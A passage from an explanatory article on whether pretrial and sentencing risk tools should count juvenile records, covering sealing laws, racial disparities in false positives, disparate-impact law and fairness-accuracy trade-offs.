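|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSA | Nothing from juvenile court | 0 | No | Manual of 2022 |
| COMPAS | Number of arrests, adult and juvenile together | Not given in the company's guide | Yes | Described as widely used in 2026 |
| Ohio pretrial tool | First arrest before 32 | 1 of 9 | Yes | Ventura County, 2022 |
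| CPAT | First arrest at 19 or younger | 15 of 82 | Yes, but not a citation | 25 Colorado counties, 2017 |
| CPAT | Open juvenile cases, warrants, supervision, revocations | 4 to 13 each | Not applicable | As above |
| CPAT-R | Two or more arrests; first arrest at 20 or younger; a missed court date | 3, 1 and 3 of 20 | Yes, if booked or fingerprinted | Denver, fiscal year 2024 |
| Pennsylvania guidelines | Adjudications for felonies and listed offenses from age 14 | Varies by offense | No | Eighth edition |
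| Federal guidelines | Recent juvenile sentences | 1 or 2 | No | Manual of 2024 |

### Juvenile data behind a form that omits them

Juvenile records can also influence a tool that has no juvenile item, if the developer used them to set the weights of its other items. In the invented county tool, an adult conviction added 20 percentage points to the chance of rearrest and a juvenile arrest added 10. Suppose that, among people of the same age, 60 percent of those with an adult conviction also have a juvenile arrest, compared with 20 percent of those without one.

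If the county never had any juvenile data, the item for adult convictions would absorb part of the missing item's effect. Its weight would be 24 points, which is the original 20 plus 4 (10 times the difference between 60 and 20 percent). If the county fitted all three items and then deleted the juvenile one from the form, the weight would stay at 20. Staff would see the same two questions in both cases, and they could learn only from the developer's files whether juvenile records had affected the weights.

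The PSA probably did not develop this way. Its manual requires local staff to use the definitions the researchers used to create the tool, which exclude juvenile history. The CPAT-R is less clear. Its pilot version had an item for prior violent arrests, which the scoring guide did not limit to adult arrests. The researchers then removed the item because it flagged Black defendants much more often than white ones. Any juvenile arrests that staff entered under it were part of the tool's development, though the final form has nowhere to enter them.

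### Who can open a sealed record

So far these examples have assumed that staff can see the juvenile record. Many people with juvenile records can get them sealed, and the practical effect depends on the state. The Washington State Partnership Council on Juvenile Justice's *Treatment and Protection of Juvenile Records* (2024), a report to the governor and legislature, compares Washington with three other western states:

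| State | Who can see the record before sealing | What happens after sealing or closure |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | The public | State criminal justice agencies keep access, as do some prosecutors and court staff |
| California | Courts, prosecutors, probation services and certain others | Access only for research, without names; destruction at age 38 |
| Oregon | Judges, court staff, prosecutors and certain others | Destruction of court files three years after the case closes |
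| Wyoming | Courts, prosecutors, police, probation and certain others | Automatic sealing with narrow exceptions; destruction on request, except for violent felonies |

In Washington, once a court seals a juvenile case, the proceedings "shall be treated as if they never occurred," and the person may answer questions accordingly. An agency that receives an inquiry may not reveal whether a record exists. But a 2015 law requires the Washington State Patrol to give sealed juvenile records to Washington criminal justice agencies, which can use them for any criminal justice purpose. Agencies in other states can get them only for decisions about firearms.

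Many people have access. Agencies in Washington have about 5,800 terminals connected to the State Patrol's system, though many agencies have several. A separate court database shows sealed juvenile cases to about 160 users, most of whom work in or for prosecutors' offices. A pretrial officer in Washington may therefore be able to open a sealed record if the officer's employer counts as a criminal justice agency. A pretrial officer in California could not do so under the sealing statute that the council cites, although California lets probation staff see juvenile records that are not sealed. These rules matter in places like Ventura County, where the probation department handles pretrial risk assessment.

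Sealing also takes time, and not every record is sealed. In Washington, courts automatically seal the records of lower-level offenses, but only after the person has met conditions such as finishing probation and paying restitution to individual victims. People with more serious offenses have to ask a judge. A defendant of 19 or 20 may not have had his record sealed yet, in which case it would be as visible as it was on the day of his disposition.

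The wording of a state's law can also affect a federal sentence. Under the federal guidelines, expunged convictions add no points, but convictions that a state set aside only to restore civil rights or remove a stigma still count. States use "sealing" and "expungement" loosely, so the label on a court order doesn't determine which rule applies. Under a similar PSA rule for adult records, staff leave out expunged convictions and missed court dates in expunged cases.

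### How a sealed arrest can still add points

Washington law permits many officials to read sealed records, but this does not show that they use them. To document that a sealed juvenile arrest had raised someone's score, a researcher would need to match score sheets to sealing orders, and none of the manuals or studies above does this. The manuals for the Ohio tool and the CPAT contain no instruction to count or ignore a sealed arrest, and their scoring rules leave two ways for one to enter the score.

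One way a sealed juvenile record can reach a risk tool is through the defendant's own answer. CPAT staff ask, "How old were you the first time you were arrested?" The manual requires them to ask even if they have already checked the databases. If the defendant truthfully answers that he was 14, but the databases show nothing because a court sealed the case, staff are to use whichever information seems more credible. People rarely invent a childhood arrest, so an interviewer might well believe him and add the 15 points.

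The Ohio guide is ambiguous on the same situation. Staff are generally supposed to accept what the defendant says unless official records directly refute it, and a missing record hardly refutes an arrest. But for the item on age at first arrest, they are supposed to use the age at first conviction if there is a discrepancy. Whether the man of 40 with a sealed arrest at 15 gets the point therefore depends on how staff read the guide.

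A person could avoid the problem by not mentioning the arrest, as Washington's statute allows, but he would have to know that his record was sealed and that he could legally answer that way. The Washington council reports widespread confusion among young people about both. It recommends that courts notify people when their records are sealed, which suggests that many never hear about it.

Under the CPAT-R, by contrast, staff use the official record if it conflicts with the defendant's account of his arrests. This protects a defendant who mentions a sealed arrest, provided that every official database has closed the entry. The court's sealing order therefore has to reach each agency that holds a copy. The Washington council recommends that the courts include sealing orders in their daily data transfers to the State Patrol and that the Patrol promptly update its files. Until then, an official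 search could still turn up a sealed case.

Copies held by private companies are even harder to correct. Washington sold juvenile court records in bulk to background check companies until 2013, and these companies can keep selling a record after a court seals it. One 22-year-old told the council that she was turned down for a job as a casino cashier after something from her past surfaced, even though a judge had approved sealing her records. Private copies are a serious problem for job seekers and tenants, but they are less likely to affect a risk score because the manuals direct staff to court, state and FBI databases rather than commercial ones.

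The Colorado pilot offers some indirect evidence of how much defendants' answers differ from official records. About 95 percent of defendants said they had at least two prior arrests, but records confirmed this for only 73 percent. The researchers took this to mean that defendants may overstate their criminal history. Some of the missing arrests may instead have been sealed, held in another state's files, or never booked. The study did not distinguish between these explanations.

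Its comparison of ages at first arrest is harder to interpret. The average age was 20 by defendants' own accounts and 22 in the records, as one would expect if some early arrests were missing from the records. The researchers reported that the difference was not statistically significant. But their published test statistic and standard error imply a gap of only about 0.2 years rather than two, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.

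## The case for leaving juvenile records out

Youth advocates argue that when courts score an adult, they should ignore what he did before he turned 18. Juvenile Law Center, a public interest law firm for children, and four other groups set out this view in Juvenile Law Center's *Comment on Proposed 2024 Amendments* (2024). They were writing to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, which issues the federal sentencing guidelines and had proposed three ways to change the points for early offenses:

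- **Option 1** would end the 2 points for juvenile confinement of 60 days or more, leaving 1 point for any recent juvenile sentence.
- **Option 2** would end points for juvenile court sentences, though judges could still cite them as a reason to depart from the guidelines.
- **Option 3** would end points for all offenses before 18, including those that led to adult convictions.

The five groups wanted Option 3. Durbin (2024), who then chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked for Option 2. The U.S. Sentencing Commission chose none of the options and kept the points for juvenile records. According to its *Youthful Individuals* (2024), it instead revised its policy statement on age so that judges may consider a lower sentence if the defendant was young at the time of the current offense or any earlier one.

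Washington State has made most of the change the advocates want. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed House Bill 1324* (2023) removed juvenile adjudications from the offender score that sets an adult's sentencing range, except those for murder and the most serious class of sex offenses. A juvenile adjudication for a nonviolent felony used to add half a point in most cases. The bill passed 50 to 48 in the House and 26 to 23 in the Senate. Its stated purposes include rehabilitation, due process and recognition of racial disproportionality in the juvenile system.

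Judges in Washington can still see and consider a juvenile record, as the ACLU of Washington points out. The act changes only the offender score, not risk tools such as STRONG-R.

### Immaturity and the fresh start

One argument advocates make is that children deserve less blame. Levick (2024), Juvenile Law Center's chief legal officer, made this argument in testimony to the Commission, *Statement of Marsha L. Levick*. She relied on Supreme Court decisions, beginning in 2005, that banned the death penalty and restricted life without parole for crimes committed before 18. The Court found that juveniles are more impulsive than adults and more vulnerable to pressure from others, and that their characters are still forming. Levick concluded that courts should not use youthful offenses to increase later punishment.

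Her conclusion goes further than the decisions, which limited punishment for crimes that people committed as juveniles. A defendant with a juvenile record is facing punishment for a crime he committed as an adult. Still, some results of counting juvenile records are hard to defend. *For the Good of the Adult*, a law review note by Dormont (1991), begins with a 13-year-old who kicked a hole in his grandmother's door after she refused to let him in. A juvenile court put him on probation for a year. When he was 18, a federal court sentenced him for an unrelated crime, and the guidelines required more prison time because of that probation.

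Blame matters less for a risk tool, which estimates what someone will do next. A 14-year-old might deserve little blame for a theft that still helps predict whether he will steal again. The advocates' case against using juvenile records in these tools therefore depends on their other claim about youth, that most young people stop offending. Levick told the Commission that about one in eight youths come into contact with the juvenile system, and that 63 percent of those have only one encounter with juvenile court. The Commission itself accepts that offending falls as people move into adulthood, a pattern known as the age-crime curve.

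These facts do not show that a juvenile record is useless for prediction. Many young people who stopped offending never come before an adult court, so no tool scores them. The people tools score have at least one new arrest, and the relevant comparison is between those with a juvenile record and those without. Levick distrusts recidivism studies because researchers define recidivism differently and follow people for different lengths of time. This criticism is fair but would apply equally to a study that found juvenile records uninformative.

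The advocates also argue that the juvenile system promised a fresh start. Keats, in *Juvenile Records Laws Must Be Reformed to Prevent Ongoing Racism*, explains that the system's founders expected courts to keep cases confidential and to seal or destroy the files, so that young people would reach adulthood with a clean slate. Levick argues that the system was never meant to impose consequences after the court's supervision ended. On this view, adding a point to a 20-year-old's bail form for an arrest at 14 breaks that promise, whether or not the point improves the prediction.

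States have kept this promise unevenly. Juvenile Law Center's *Failed Policies, Forfeited Futures* (2014) rated every state's treatment of juvenile records and found only five that expunged them automatically. The ratings did not cover arrests that never led to an adjudication. The report favored destroying records over sealing them, because a sealed file still exists. Levick adds that in states where people have to ask a court to seal a record, fees, unpaid restitution and poor notice keep many records open, especially those of people with little money. Two defendants with the same past can therefore have different risk scores because only one knew how to file a petition.

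But the promise of a fresh start often came with conditions. Under District of Columbia law, for example, a juvenile adjudication was not a conviction, but judges could still consult juvenile records when sentencing adults. In *United States of America v. Reco Vondell Johnson* (1994), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit reasoned that society can withdraw its leniency once a juvenile offender becomes a repeat offender. This reasoning works better for sentencing than for bail, because a defendant awaiting trial may be innocent of the new charge and so have done nothing to forfeit his fresh start.

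### How a neutral item can reproduce a disparity

The advocates' argument about race is that criminal history items seem objective, but each one reflects earlier decisions by police, prosecutors and courts. Mapping Pretrial Injustice, an advocacy website that tracks pretrial tools, makes this argument and reports that 95 percent of the jurisdictions in its database count prior arrests, current charges or pending charges. It does not give a separate figure for juvenile arrests.

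An item can burden one group more than another even if it applies to everyone and the groups behave identically. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, 200 of whom are persistent offenders. Half of the persistent offenders and a tenth of the other 800 people commit a crime as adults. Each group therefore has 180 adult offenders (100 plus 80), or 18 percent, and 820 people who commit no crime as adults.

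The groups differ only in how police treated them as teenagers. In group A, police arrested 30 percent of the persistent offenders and 2 percent of the others before they turned 18. In group B, where patrols were heavier, police arrested 60 percent and 5 percent. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that a juvenile arrest says nothing more about a person's future once we know whether he is a persistent offender. If a tool flags everyone with a juvenile arrest, the results are as follows:

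| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent offenders flagged | 60 of 200 | 120 of 200 |
| Others flagged | 16 of 800 | 40 of 800 |
| Total flagged | 76 | 160 |
| Flagged, and offend as adults | 31.6 | 64 |
| Flagged, and do not offend as adults | 44.4 | 96 |

(The fractions arise because these are averages. In group A, half of 60 plus a tenth of 16 is 31.6.)

The tool flags more than twice as many people in group B as in group A, but its flags are about equally reliable in both groups. Among flagged people, 42 percent in group A and 40 percent in group B go on to offend. These rates are close because persistent offenders make up a similar share of the flagged people, 79 percent in group A and 75 percent in group B. A county that checked only for equal reliability would probably be satisfied.

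The false positive rates differ much more. Of the 820 people in each group who commit no crime as adults, the tool flags 5.4 percent in group A (44.4 people) and 11.7 percent in group B (96 people). A law-abiding adult in group B is more than twice as likely to be flagged. Both groups offend at the same rate, so this difference comes entirely from the juvenile arrests. Lighter policing also benefits group A's offenders, since the tool misses 148 of them but only 116 of group B's.

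The example has so far used actual crimes, but a real county would have only arrests, which Mayson's *Bias In, Bias Out* calls a poor proxy for crime. If police arrest 30 percent of adult offenders in group A and 60 percent in group B, the rearrest rate among flagged people is about 13 percent in group A (30 percent of 42 percent) and 24 percent in group B (60 percent of 40 percent). Group B's flagged members look nearly twice as risky, although they are slightly less likely to commit a crime.

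These data could mislead even a county that was trying to be fair. If it built one tool for both groups, the tool would predict a rearrest rate of about 20 percent for anyone with a juvenile arrest (48 rearrests among 236 people). The county would find that people with a juvenile arrest in group A were rearrested less often than predicted, and those in group B more often. It might decide that the tool scored group B too low and raise that group's scores, even though group B's rearrest rate was higher only because police had caught more of its offenders.

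The example assumes that the two groups behave alike, so it cannot show why Black youths have more arrests in reality. It shows only that an item can treat the groups unequally even if its flags are equally reliable for both, or if one group has a higher rearrest rate. There is some evidence of a similar effect in actual tools. In *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, Zilka, Butcher and colleagues (2023) estimated that four tools then in use gave Black people scores 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points higher than white people with similar arrest records. The gap was 4.5 to 11.0 points when they compared people who had committed similar crimes, using partly synthetic data to fill in offenses that police never recorded.

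The federal guidelines offer a simpler example of a race-neutral rule with unequal effects. In fiscal year 2022, 940 people received at least one point for a juvenile adjudication. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Juvenile Adjudications Do Not Receive Points* compares them with younger defendants whose points all came from other offenses:

| | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one juvenile adjudication point (940 people) | 53.9% | 31.4% | 10.4% |
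| Other criminal history points only, aged 25 or under (3,213 people) | 38.9% | 44.1% | 13.7% |

Levick instead compared them with people of all ages who had other criminal history points. About 30 percent of that group were Black, which makes the contrast look larger. The younger group is a better comparison because juvenile points lapse after five years and so mostly affect young adults. Even so, Black people outnumbered white people by about five to one among those with juvenile points, and by less than three to one in the younger group. The figures don't measure how much of this difference comes from conduct and how much from decisions by police and courts.

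### Why federal law offers little help

A defendant challenging a juvenile item as racially discriminatory would probably turn first to the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause. However, the Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that a law does not violate the clause merely because it affects one race more than another, and it confirmed in *Arlington Heights* (1977) that a challenger must prove discriminatory intent. If a county adds a point for any juvenile arrest, whatever the person's race, evidence that the point falls mostly on Black defendants is therefore not enough. Intent would be difficult to prove if the county had chosen the item because it predicted rearrest.

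Civil rights regulations once offered another way to challenge the use of juvenile records. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars racial discrimination in programs that receive federal money, including many police and probation departments. From 1966, Justice Department regulations also barred these programs from using "criteria or methods of administration" that had a discriminatory effect. This is known as disparate-impact liability, and it does not require proof of intent. An item on a risk tool could plausibly have counted as such a criterion.

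Defendants could make little use of the regulations after 2001, when the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* that private individuals could not sue to enforce them. That left enforcement to the federal government, which has now largely abandoned it. In Executive Order 14281, signed on April 23, 2025, President Trump directed all agencies to give disparate-impact rules a lower priority and the attorney general to repeal or amend the Title VI regulations that contained them (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity*, 2025).

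The Department of Justice (2025) removed the provision on discriminatory effects from its regulations in a final rule that took effect on December 10, 2025. The department said it would no longer pursue disparate-impact claims under Title VI against the programs it funds. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) amended its regulations in the same way in June 2026.

The Justice Department mainly argues that Title VI itself prohibits only intentional discrimination, so regulations under it should not go further. It also argues that the threat of liability pushes officials to consider race to even out results, which the Equal Protection Clause may forbid. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order* rejects the administration's reading of the law. The coalition also objects that the order pushed agencies to ask courts to lift consent decrees and injunctions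 from earlier disparate-impact cases.

Federal policy is not entirely consistent. The law firm Pillsbury notes that in July 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi had recommended that recipients of federal money evaluate the racial impact of neutral-looking criteria. The new rule ends a federal restriction on such criteria but doesn't require anyone to keep using them. A county can still drop a juvenile item, and a legislature can do what Washington's did. The department's worry about officials treating people differently by race also seems less relevant to such a change, because the county would remove the item for everyone.

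Even if courts looked at effects, they would have to decide which effects mattered. In the two-group example, the flag is about equally reliable for both groups but produces very different false positive rates. Mayson concludes that the law gives no useful guidance on which measure of equality to prefer.

### Whether the argument rules out all criminal history

One objection to leaving out only juvenile records is that adult records have the same flaw. In the two-group example, police arrest 54 of the 180 adult offenders in group A and 108 of the 180 in group B. A tool that ignored juvenile arrests but counted adult ones would still add points for twice as many offenders in group B as in group A, even though both groups committed the same number of crimes.

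The D.C. Circuit made a version of this objection in the Johnson case. Reco Johnson was 19 when he committed a federal drug offense, and nine of his ten criminal history points came from offenses before he turned 18. He was sentenced to 140 months in prison. Without those nine points, he would have received the mandatory minimum of 120 months.

Congress had required the federal guidelines to be "entirely neutral" as to race and socioeconomic status. Johnson argued that the juvenile points broke this rule because race and class influenced how officials in the juvenile system used their broad discretion. The majority replied that adult justice also involves discretion, since prosecutors can reduce charges and accept plea bargains, and juries can acquit. It reasoned that if discretion made a record unusable, courts would have to ignore all criminal history, which Congress clearly did not intend.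 The majority also noted that Johnson did not claim to be innocent of his juvenile offenses or to have suffered discrimination in his own cases.

Advocates reply that the juvenile system has more discretion and fewer safeguards than the adult one. The claim about discretion is plausible for arrests. Raphael and Rozo found that California police booked a much smaller share of the juveniles they arrested than of the adults, so officers' decisions more often determined whether a young person would have a lasting record. Some of the difference may reflect less serious offenses, and more discretion does not prove that police used it unfairly. But it does mean that unequal treatment can have a greater effect on who has a record.

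Young people also encounter police at school, where adults rarely do. Levick points out that Black and Latino youths are more likely to attend schools with police officers and are overrepresented among the students whom schools refer to juvenile court. A hallway fight might lead to detention at one school and an arrest at another. If the arrest later counts toward a bail risk score, that score partly reflects which school the defendant attended.

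Juvenile courts have weaker safeguards than adult criminal courts, which matters most when a risk tool counts adjudications. Prosecutors must prove an offense beyond a reasonable doubt, and youths have the right to a lawyer and to confront witnesses, but the Constitution does not guarantee them a jury. Levick adds that young people are especially likely to confess falsely, citing a study in which false confessions were involved in 42 percent of juvenile exonerations and 15 percent of all exonerations. These percentages cover only exonerations, so they don't measure how many juvenile adjudications are wrong.

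Judges also have unusual freedom over what happens after an adjudication. In her dissent in the Johnson case, Judge Patricia Wald explained that most states based juvenile confinement on the child's needs more than on the offense. A judge might send a boy away for 60 days because his home was unsafe, and those days would count like an adult jail sentence under the federal guidelines. Wald cited Gerald Gault, who was 15 when a court committed him to a state school until age 21 for making lewd phone calls. An adult would have faced a $50 fine and at most two months in jail.

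This freedom could widen the racial gap in scores. According to Levick, two-thirds of the people who received 2 points for juvenile confinement in fiscal year 2022 were Black, compared with 46 percent of those who received 1 point for another juvenile sentence. More serious offenses might account for part of the difference. The Commission's Option 1 would have ended the extra point for confinement, but only 363 people received a 2-point addition that year, fewer than 1 percent of those with any criminal history points.

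The reply is a reason for courts to treat juvenile records differently from adult ones, but it does not by itself justify ignoring them. Wald wanted the court to strike down the automatic points because they treated juvenile and adult sentences as equivalent. She agreed with the majority in rejecting Johnson's constitutional claim and would still have let judges consider juvenile conduct that was similar to the new offense and close to it in time.

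## The case for keeping juvenile records

Suppose police arrest two 19-year-olds for the same armed robbery. Neither has an adult record. One has never been in trouble, but juvenile courts found that the other committed robberies at 15, 16 and 17. The PSA gives them the same score because it counts nothing from juvenile court. Supporters of keeping juvenile records in risk tools think a judge should not have to set bail using a score that treats the two alike.

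Leaving out juvenile records matters most for young defendants. A 19-year-old has had only about a year to build up an adult record or stay out of trouble, compared with two decades for a 40-year-old, so his juvenile record may be the only history he has. Without it, a tool has little information about him except the current charge and his age. Age already counts heavily in some tools. Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the “black box”* describes an analysis by Megan Stevenson and Christopher Slobogin that attributed about 60 percent of the COMPAS violence score to age. A score based mainly on age gives each young man roughly the average risk for his age group, so it overstates the risk of a man with no juvenile record by scoring him much like one who committed robberies as a juvenile.

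### Early and repeated offending

People who offend early and often are more likely than others to offend later. *Distributional Consequences of Expunging Juvenile Delinquency Records* (Funk and Polsby, 1997) cites many studies with this finding, including one that followed 411 males and found continuity in aggression and violence from age 8 to 32. *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment* (Berk and Elzarka, 2019) reports that machine learning has also shown higher risk among people who start early, though a link with later arrests may partly reflect policing.

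Funk and Polsby write that chronic adult offenders without a history of juvenile delinquency are exceedingly rare. This can be true even if most delinquents never become chronic offenders. Suppose 50 of 1,000 adults are chronic offenders, and 45 of those 50 have a juvenile record, as do 155 of the other 950. Then 45 of the 200 people with a record are chronic offenders, which is fewer than a quarter, compared with only 5 of the 800 people without one. Youth advocates can therefore be right that most young people stop offending, even if a juvenile record is a useful predictor.

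Funk and Polsby warned, citing estimates, that juvenile arrest rates for violent crime would double by 2010. Instead, juvenile arrests fell steeply after the mid-1990s. Their main argument doesn't depend on that forecast.

### The lemons argument

Funk and Polsby are mainly concerned about young people who have no juvenile record. They borrow from the economist George Akerlof's 1970 explanation of used car prices. The seller knows whether a car is a "lemon," but the buyer can't tell and offers the price of an average car, so good cars sell for less than they are worth and lemons sell for more.

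Funk and Polsby argue that if a state destroys juvenile records, a judge sentencing a 19-year-old can't tell whether he is a first offender or once had four thefts on file. A defendant with a clean past can't prove it, because his file looks the same as an expunged one. Funk and Polsby expect the judge to compromise on a sentence that is too harsh for a real first offender and too lenient for a repeat offender. On this view, expungement harms young defendants who stayed out of trouble as juveniles.

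They also expect some judges to fill the gap by guessing from a defendant's race, perhaps unconsciously. Suppose police rearrest 15 percent of young defendants with no juvenile record and 45 percent of those with one. In group A, 10 percent of young defendants have a record. In group B, which police patrol more heavily, 30 percent do. A judge who knows these averages but can't see anyone's record might estimate the risk of rearrest as follows:

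| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual risk, no juvenile record | 15% | 15% |
| Actual risk, juvenile record | 45% | 45% |
| Judge's estimate for everyone | 18% | 24% |

Defendants with a clean past appear riskier than they are, by three percentage points in group A and nine in group B. Funk and Polsby (1998), in *The Problem of Lemons and Why We Must Retain Juvenile Crime Records*, call this extra burden a "surtax" on Black, Hispanic and poor young people. Their argument was theoretical, and they acknowledged in their 1997 article that no study had compared the sentences of first offenders in places that expunged aggressively with those elsewhere.

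Funk and Polsby use "employer" to cover judges, admissions officers, creditors and others who assess people's pasts. Their basic idea applies to courts, since anyone who lacks information about individuals may fall back on averages. But judges often have more information than actual employers do. Probation staff may give them a background report, and in some states, such as Washington, criminal justice agencies can still open sealed files. The argument is strongest where the state destroys records early.

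Judges also have less freedom than employers to act on a hunch. An employer can reject an applicant without giving a reason, but a federal judge starts from written sentencing rules under which an empty record adds no points, and the law forbids judges to sentence by race. Judges have more room to guess when they set bail. In Akerlof's market, owners of good cars stop selling, which lowers the average quality and pushes prices down further. That spiral doesn't occur in court because defendants can't withdraw.

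The racial part of the argument applies even less well to risk tools. If groups A and B are the same size, a tool with no information on race or juvenile records would give everyone a risk of 21 percent. Without those records, it would rate people with clean pasts in both groups six points too high. But the error would no longer be larger for those in group B, and group B as a whole would score below its actual rearrest rate of 24 percent. The "surtax" would return only if other items on the form acted as substitutes for race.

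Funk and Polsby also argue that teenagers have less reason to obey the law if they expect the state to erase their records. This argument depends on teenagers knowing the rules for erasing records, which confuse many young people in Washington.

### Whether a biased record is still useful

Opponents of using juvenile records object that the records reflect decisions by police and courts as well as young people's conduct. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2018) acknowledge in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* that a prior record can carry forward earlier unjust treatment. Supporters of keeping the records can accept both points, but reply that a biased record can still contain information.

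The earlier example of unequal policing supports this reply. In group B, which had the heavier patrols, 40 percent of people with a juvenile arrest offended as adults, compared with 14 percent of those without one. In group A, the figures were 42 and 16 percent. A juvenile arrest therefore helped predict adult offending in both groups. The example doesn't show whether using that information is worth the extra false positives in group B.

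The amount of bias probably also varies by offense. Berk and Elzarka note that police may have substantial discretion over minor crimes such as loitering. They argue that 911 calls largely determine where big-city police go, and that residents of disadvantaged neighborhoods call more often. This could bring more police to those neighborhoods and give residents longer arrest records without any racial hostility. The records would still contain error, because two people who commit the same offense could have different chances of arrest.

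A single arrest may be especially misleading. Padgaonkar, Baker and colleagues studied 1,216 adolescents after a first arrest, and the Black youths reported committing fewer earlier offenses than the white youths. If this pattern holds more widely, a tool that treats every first arrest alike will tend to overstate how much Black youths have offended.

Supporters also point out that a juvenile record may still influence a judge after a score stops counting it, as it can in Washington. A tool gives the same record the same points each time, whereas two judges may react to it differently. The research group Child Trends (2020) reports that assessments used in juvenile justice give officials consistent criteria and on average predict offending better than professional judgment does, but also that they are more likely to misclassify youths of color as high-risk. These findings cover whole assessments,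 so they don't show how consistently judges treat juvenile history.

### Berk's view of the trade-offs

Richard Berk, a criminologist and statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks elected officials and courts should decide how to balance accuracy against fairness. In *Accuracy and Fairness for Juvenile Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, 2019), he illustrates the trade-offs by predicting recidivism for juvenile offenders with data from a demonstration project. Berk writes that the project went well but implied criticism of existing practices, and that a key agency withdrew its support, saying it was satisfied with its current procedures.

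That illustration concerns young people whom the justice system assesses as juveniles, so it doesn't test whether juvenile records improve predictions about adults. Berk's more general point is that a tool can be unfair in several ways and that correcting one kind of unfairness can worsen another. Berk, Heidari and colleagues show this with invented figures for 1,000 women and 1,500 men on parole:

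| | Women | Men | Men, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People rearrested | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Rearrested people whom the tool missed | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Other people whom the tool flagged | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Wrong predictions of rearrest | 40% | 25% | 20% |
| Wrong predictions of no rearrest | 40% | 57% | 40% |

Before the adjustment, the tool misses the same share of rearrested women and rearrested men, and it wrongly flags the same share of women and men who are not rearrested. But because men are rearrested more often, its predictions that someone will not be rearrested are wrong more often for men. The adjustment makes those predictions equally reliable for both sexes, but the tool then misses 40 percent of rearrested women and 20 percent of rearrested men.

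Fairness requirements can also reduce accuracy. If a developer has already found the most accurate way to use the available data, an added requirement can't raise accuracy and may lower it. The same is true of removing an informative item such as a juvenile adjudication. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) found in the Broward County data that meeting several common definitions of fairness could substantially reduce public safety, but that maximizing safety alone could produce stark racial disparities.

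Making a risk tool fairer doesn't always make it much less accurate. *Using algorithms to address trade‐offs inherent in predicting recidivism* compared three ways of reducing bias in a federal tool, using records of 67,784 matched Black and white people under supervision. All three versions predicted arrests for violent crime about equally well, scoring 0.71 to 0.72 on an accuracy measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the correlation between race and risk score ranged from zero to 0.21. The versions still differed in how they balanced false positives against the reliability of high-risk predictions.

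Someone must also decide how bad each kind of error is. Wrongly releasing a man may harm a victim much more than wrongly detaining him would harm him. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025) proposes giving each error an explicit weight and minimizing the weighted total, while allowing only a small difference between groups in the share of future failures that the tool misses. This makes the weights visible, but officials still have to choose them.

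Berk's own tools have differed in their use of juvenile history. A homicide forecasting model he built for parolees used age at first juvenile offense, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette. Berk and Elzarka excluded all juvenile arrests from a tool they tested on data from 300,000 people arraigned between 2007 and 2015. They also excluded adult arrests for less serious crimes but kept those for major felonies.

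If officials had assumed that none of these people would be arrested again after release, they would have been wrong 43 percent of the time. When the first version of Berk and Elzarka's tool predicted no arrest, it was wrong for 32 percent of white people and 31 percent of Black people. When it predicted a violent arrest, it was wrong for 79 percent of white people and 77 percent of Black people. The tool's predictions of no arrest therefore improved on a blanket guess without using juvenile arrests, though these results don't show how much those arrests would have added. The tool still had some information about early offending, because it used the age at which people first faced adult charges.

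### Counting only recent or violent adjudications

A narrower case for keeping juvenile records would have risk tools count only recent or violent adjudications and never an arrest alone. A tool could, for example, count any adjudication from the past five years and violent ones for longer. The shoplifting arrest at 14 would add nothing to the 20-year-old's score, but the three robberies would count against the 19-year-old. Most cases referred to juvenile court would not count, because they end without an adjudication.

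Even Funk and Polsby accept part of this compromise. They think expunging minor, isolated offenses probably does little harm, and they praised the laws of Virginia and Illinois in the 1990s for keeping records of more serious crimes. Illinois let people ask a court to expunge arrests that never led to a petition and, after ten years without an adult conviction, most adjudications. Current sentencing rules have similar limits. Pennsylvania counts juvenile adjudications only for felonies and listed offenses, and the federal rules put a five-year limit on most juvenile points.

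Excluding bare arrests would probably make a tool look less accurate. Berk and Elzarka found that, for adults, past arrests predict new arrests better than convictions do. Some of that advantage could come from predicting whom police will arrest rather than who will commit a crime. Berk and Elzarka also warn that convictions are an imperfect record of what people did, because about 90 percent of adult cases end in plea bargains and the final charge often differs from the actual conduct.

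Counting only violent offenses is harder to justify if the aim is to predict any new offense. CSG Justice Center's *Research and Resource Companion for High-Risk Youth and Challenging Cases Bench Cards* advises judges that the severity of a youth's offense is not a strong indicator of future offending. A boy with one serious assault may be less likely to offend again than one with five recent thefts. A violence-only rule could also raise the Black share of those who receive points, even as it reduced the total, because Black youths, at least in California, make up a much larger share of arrests for robbery than for minor drug offenses.

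## The case for changing what is predicted or what a score may justify

Some critics think the racial gap in risk scores comes mostly from the event a tool predicts, and that the harm comes from what courts do with the prediction. They therefore think a county would change little by dropping its juvenile item.

### Why changing the items may do little

Mayson, a law professor, compares prediction to a mirror. A developer finds the traits that were associated with rearrest in the past and assumes they will be in the future. If police arrested one group more often in the past, an accurate tool will predict more arrests for that group, whichever items it uses. In the first county example, police rearrested 35 percent of group A and 26 percent of group B, so accurate scores must average those same percentages. Deleting an item can bring the averages closer together only by making the scores predict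 rearrest less accurately for at least one group.

Mayson argues that ignoring race can make scores less fair. She once worked as a public defender in New Orleans, where, by her account, police constantly arrested Black men for trivial things and hardly ever arrested white men. She could therefore infer little from three past arrests if the client was Black, but a good deal if he was white. A tool that ignores race gives both men the same points for those arrests, which overstates the Black man's risk relative to the white man's. Mayson argues that allowing the tool to give an arrest less weight for Black defendants would make its scores more accurate and less unequal.

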